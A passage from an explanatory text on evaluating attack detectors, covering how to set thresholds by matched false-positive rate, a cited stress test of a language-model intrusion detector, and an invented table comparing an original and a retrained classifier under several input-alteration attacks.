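Retraining changes the scale of the classifier's scores, so a threshold of 0.5 may no longer be equally strict. The tester should set each version's threshold on clean validation data so that both have the same false-positive rate, then compare their recall. Checking the false-positive rate also shows whether a classifier catches altered inputs only because it flags everything. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) uses this check on a language model that detects network intrusions. The model's false-positive rate was 0.8% in the attack test, so its good detection there did not come from flagging everything. On traffic from a different dataset, the same check showed that the model was flagging too much.

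In this invented example, an attacker alters only the positive cases, the scores follow the normal model used earlier, and both thresholds allow 5% false positives.

| Attack | Original, ROC-AUC | Original, recall | Repaired, ROC-AUC | Repaired, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 75% | 0.93 | 67% |
| Old generator | 0.40 | 2% | 0.92 | 63% |
| New generator | 0.90 | 57% | 0.78 | 29% |
| Per-input attack aimed at each version | 0.36 | 2% | 0.71 | 19% |

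The repair works almost perfectly when tested against the old generator. But the per-input attack still cuts recall to 19%, which is worse than the ROC-AUC of 0.71 might suggest. Each measured difference also needs a paired bootstrap interval.

As with classifiers A and B, which version to deploy depends on how common attacks are. The repaired classifier catches 8 percentage points fewer of the unaltered positive cases but about 18 points more of the altered ones, so it catches more overall only if attackers alter more than about 31% of positive cases.
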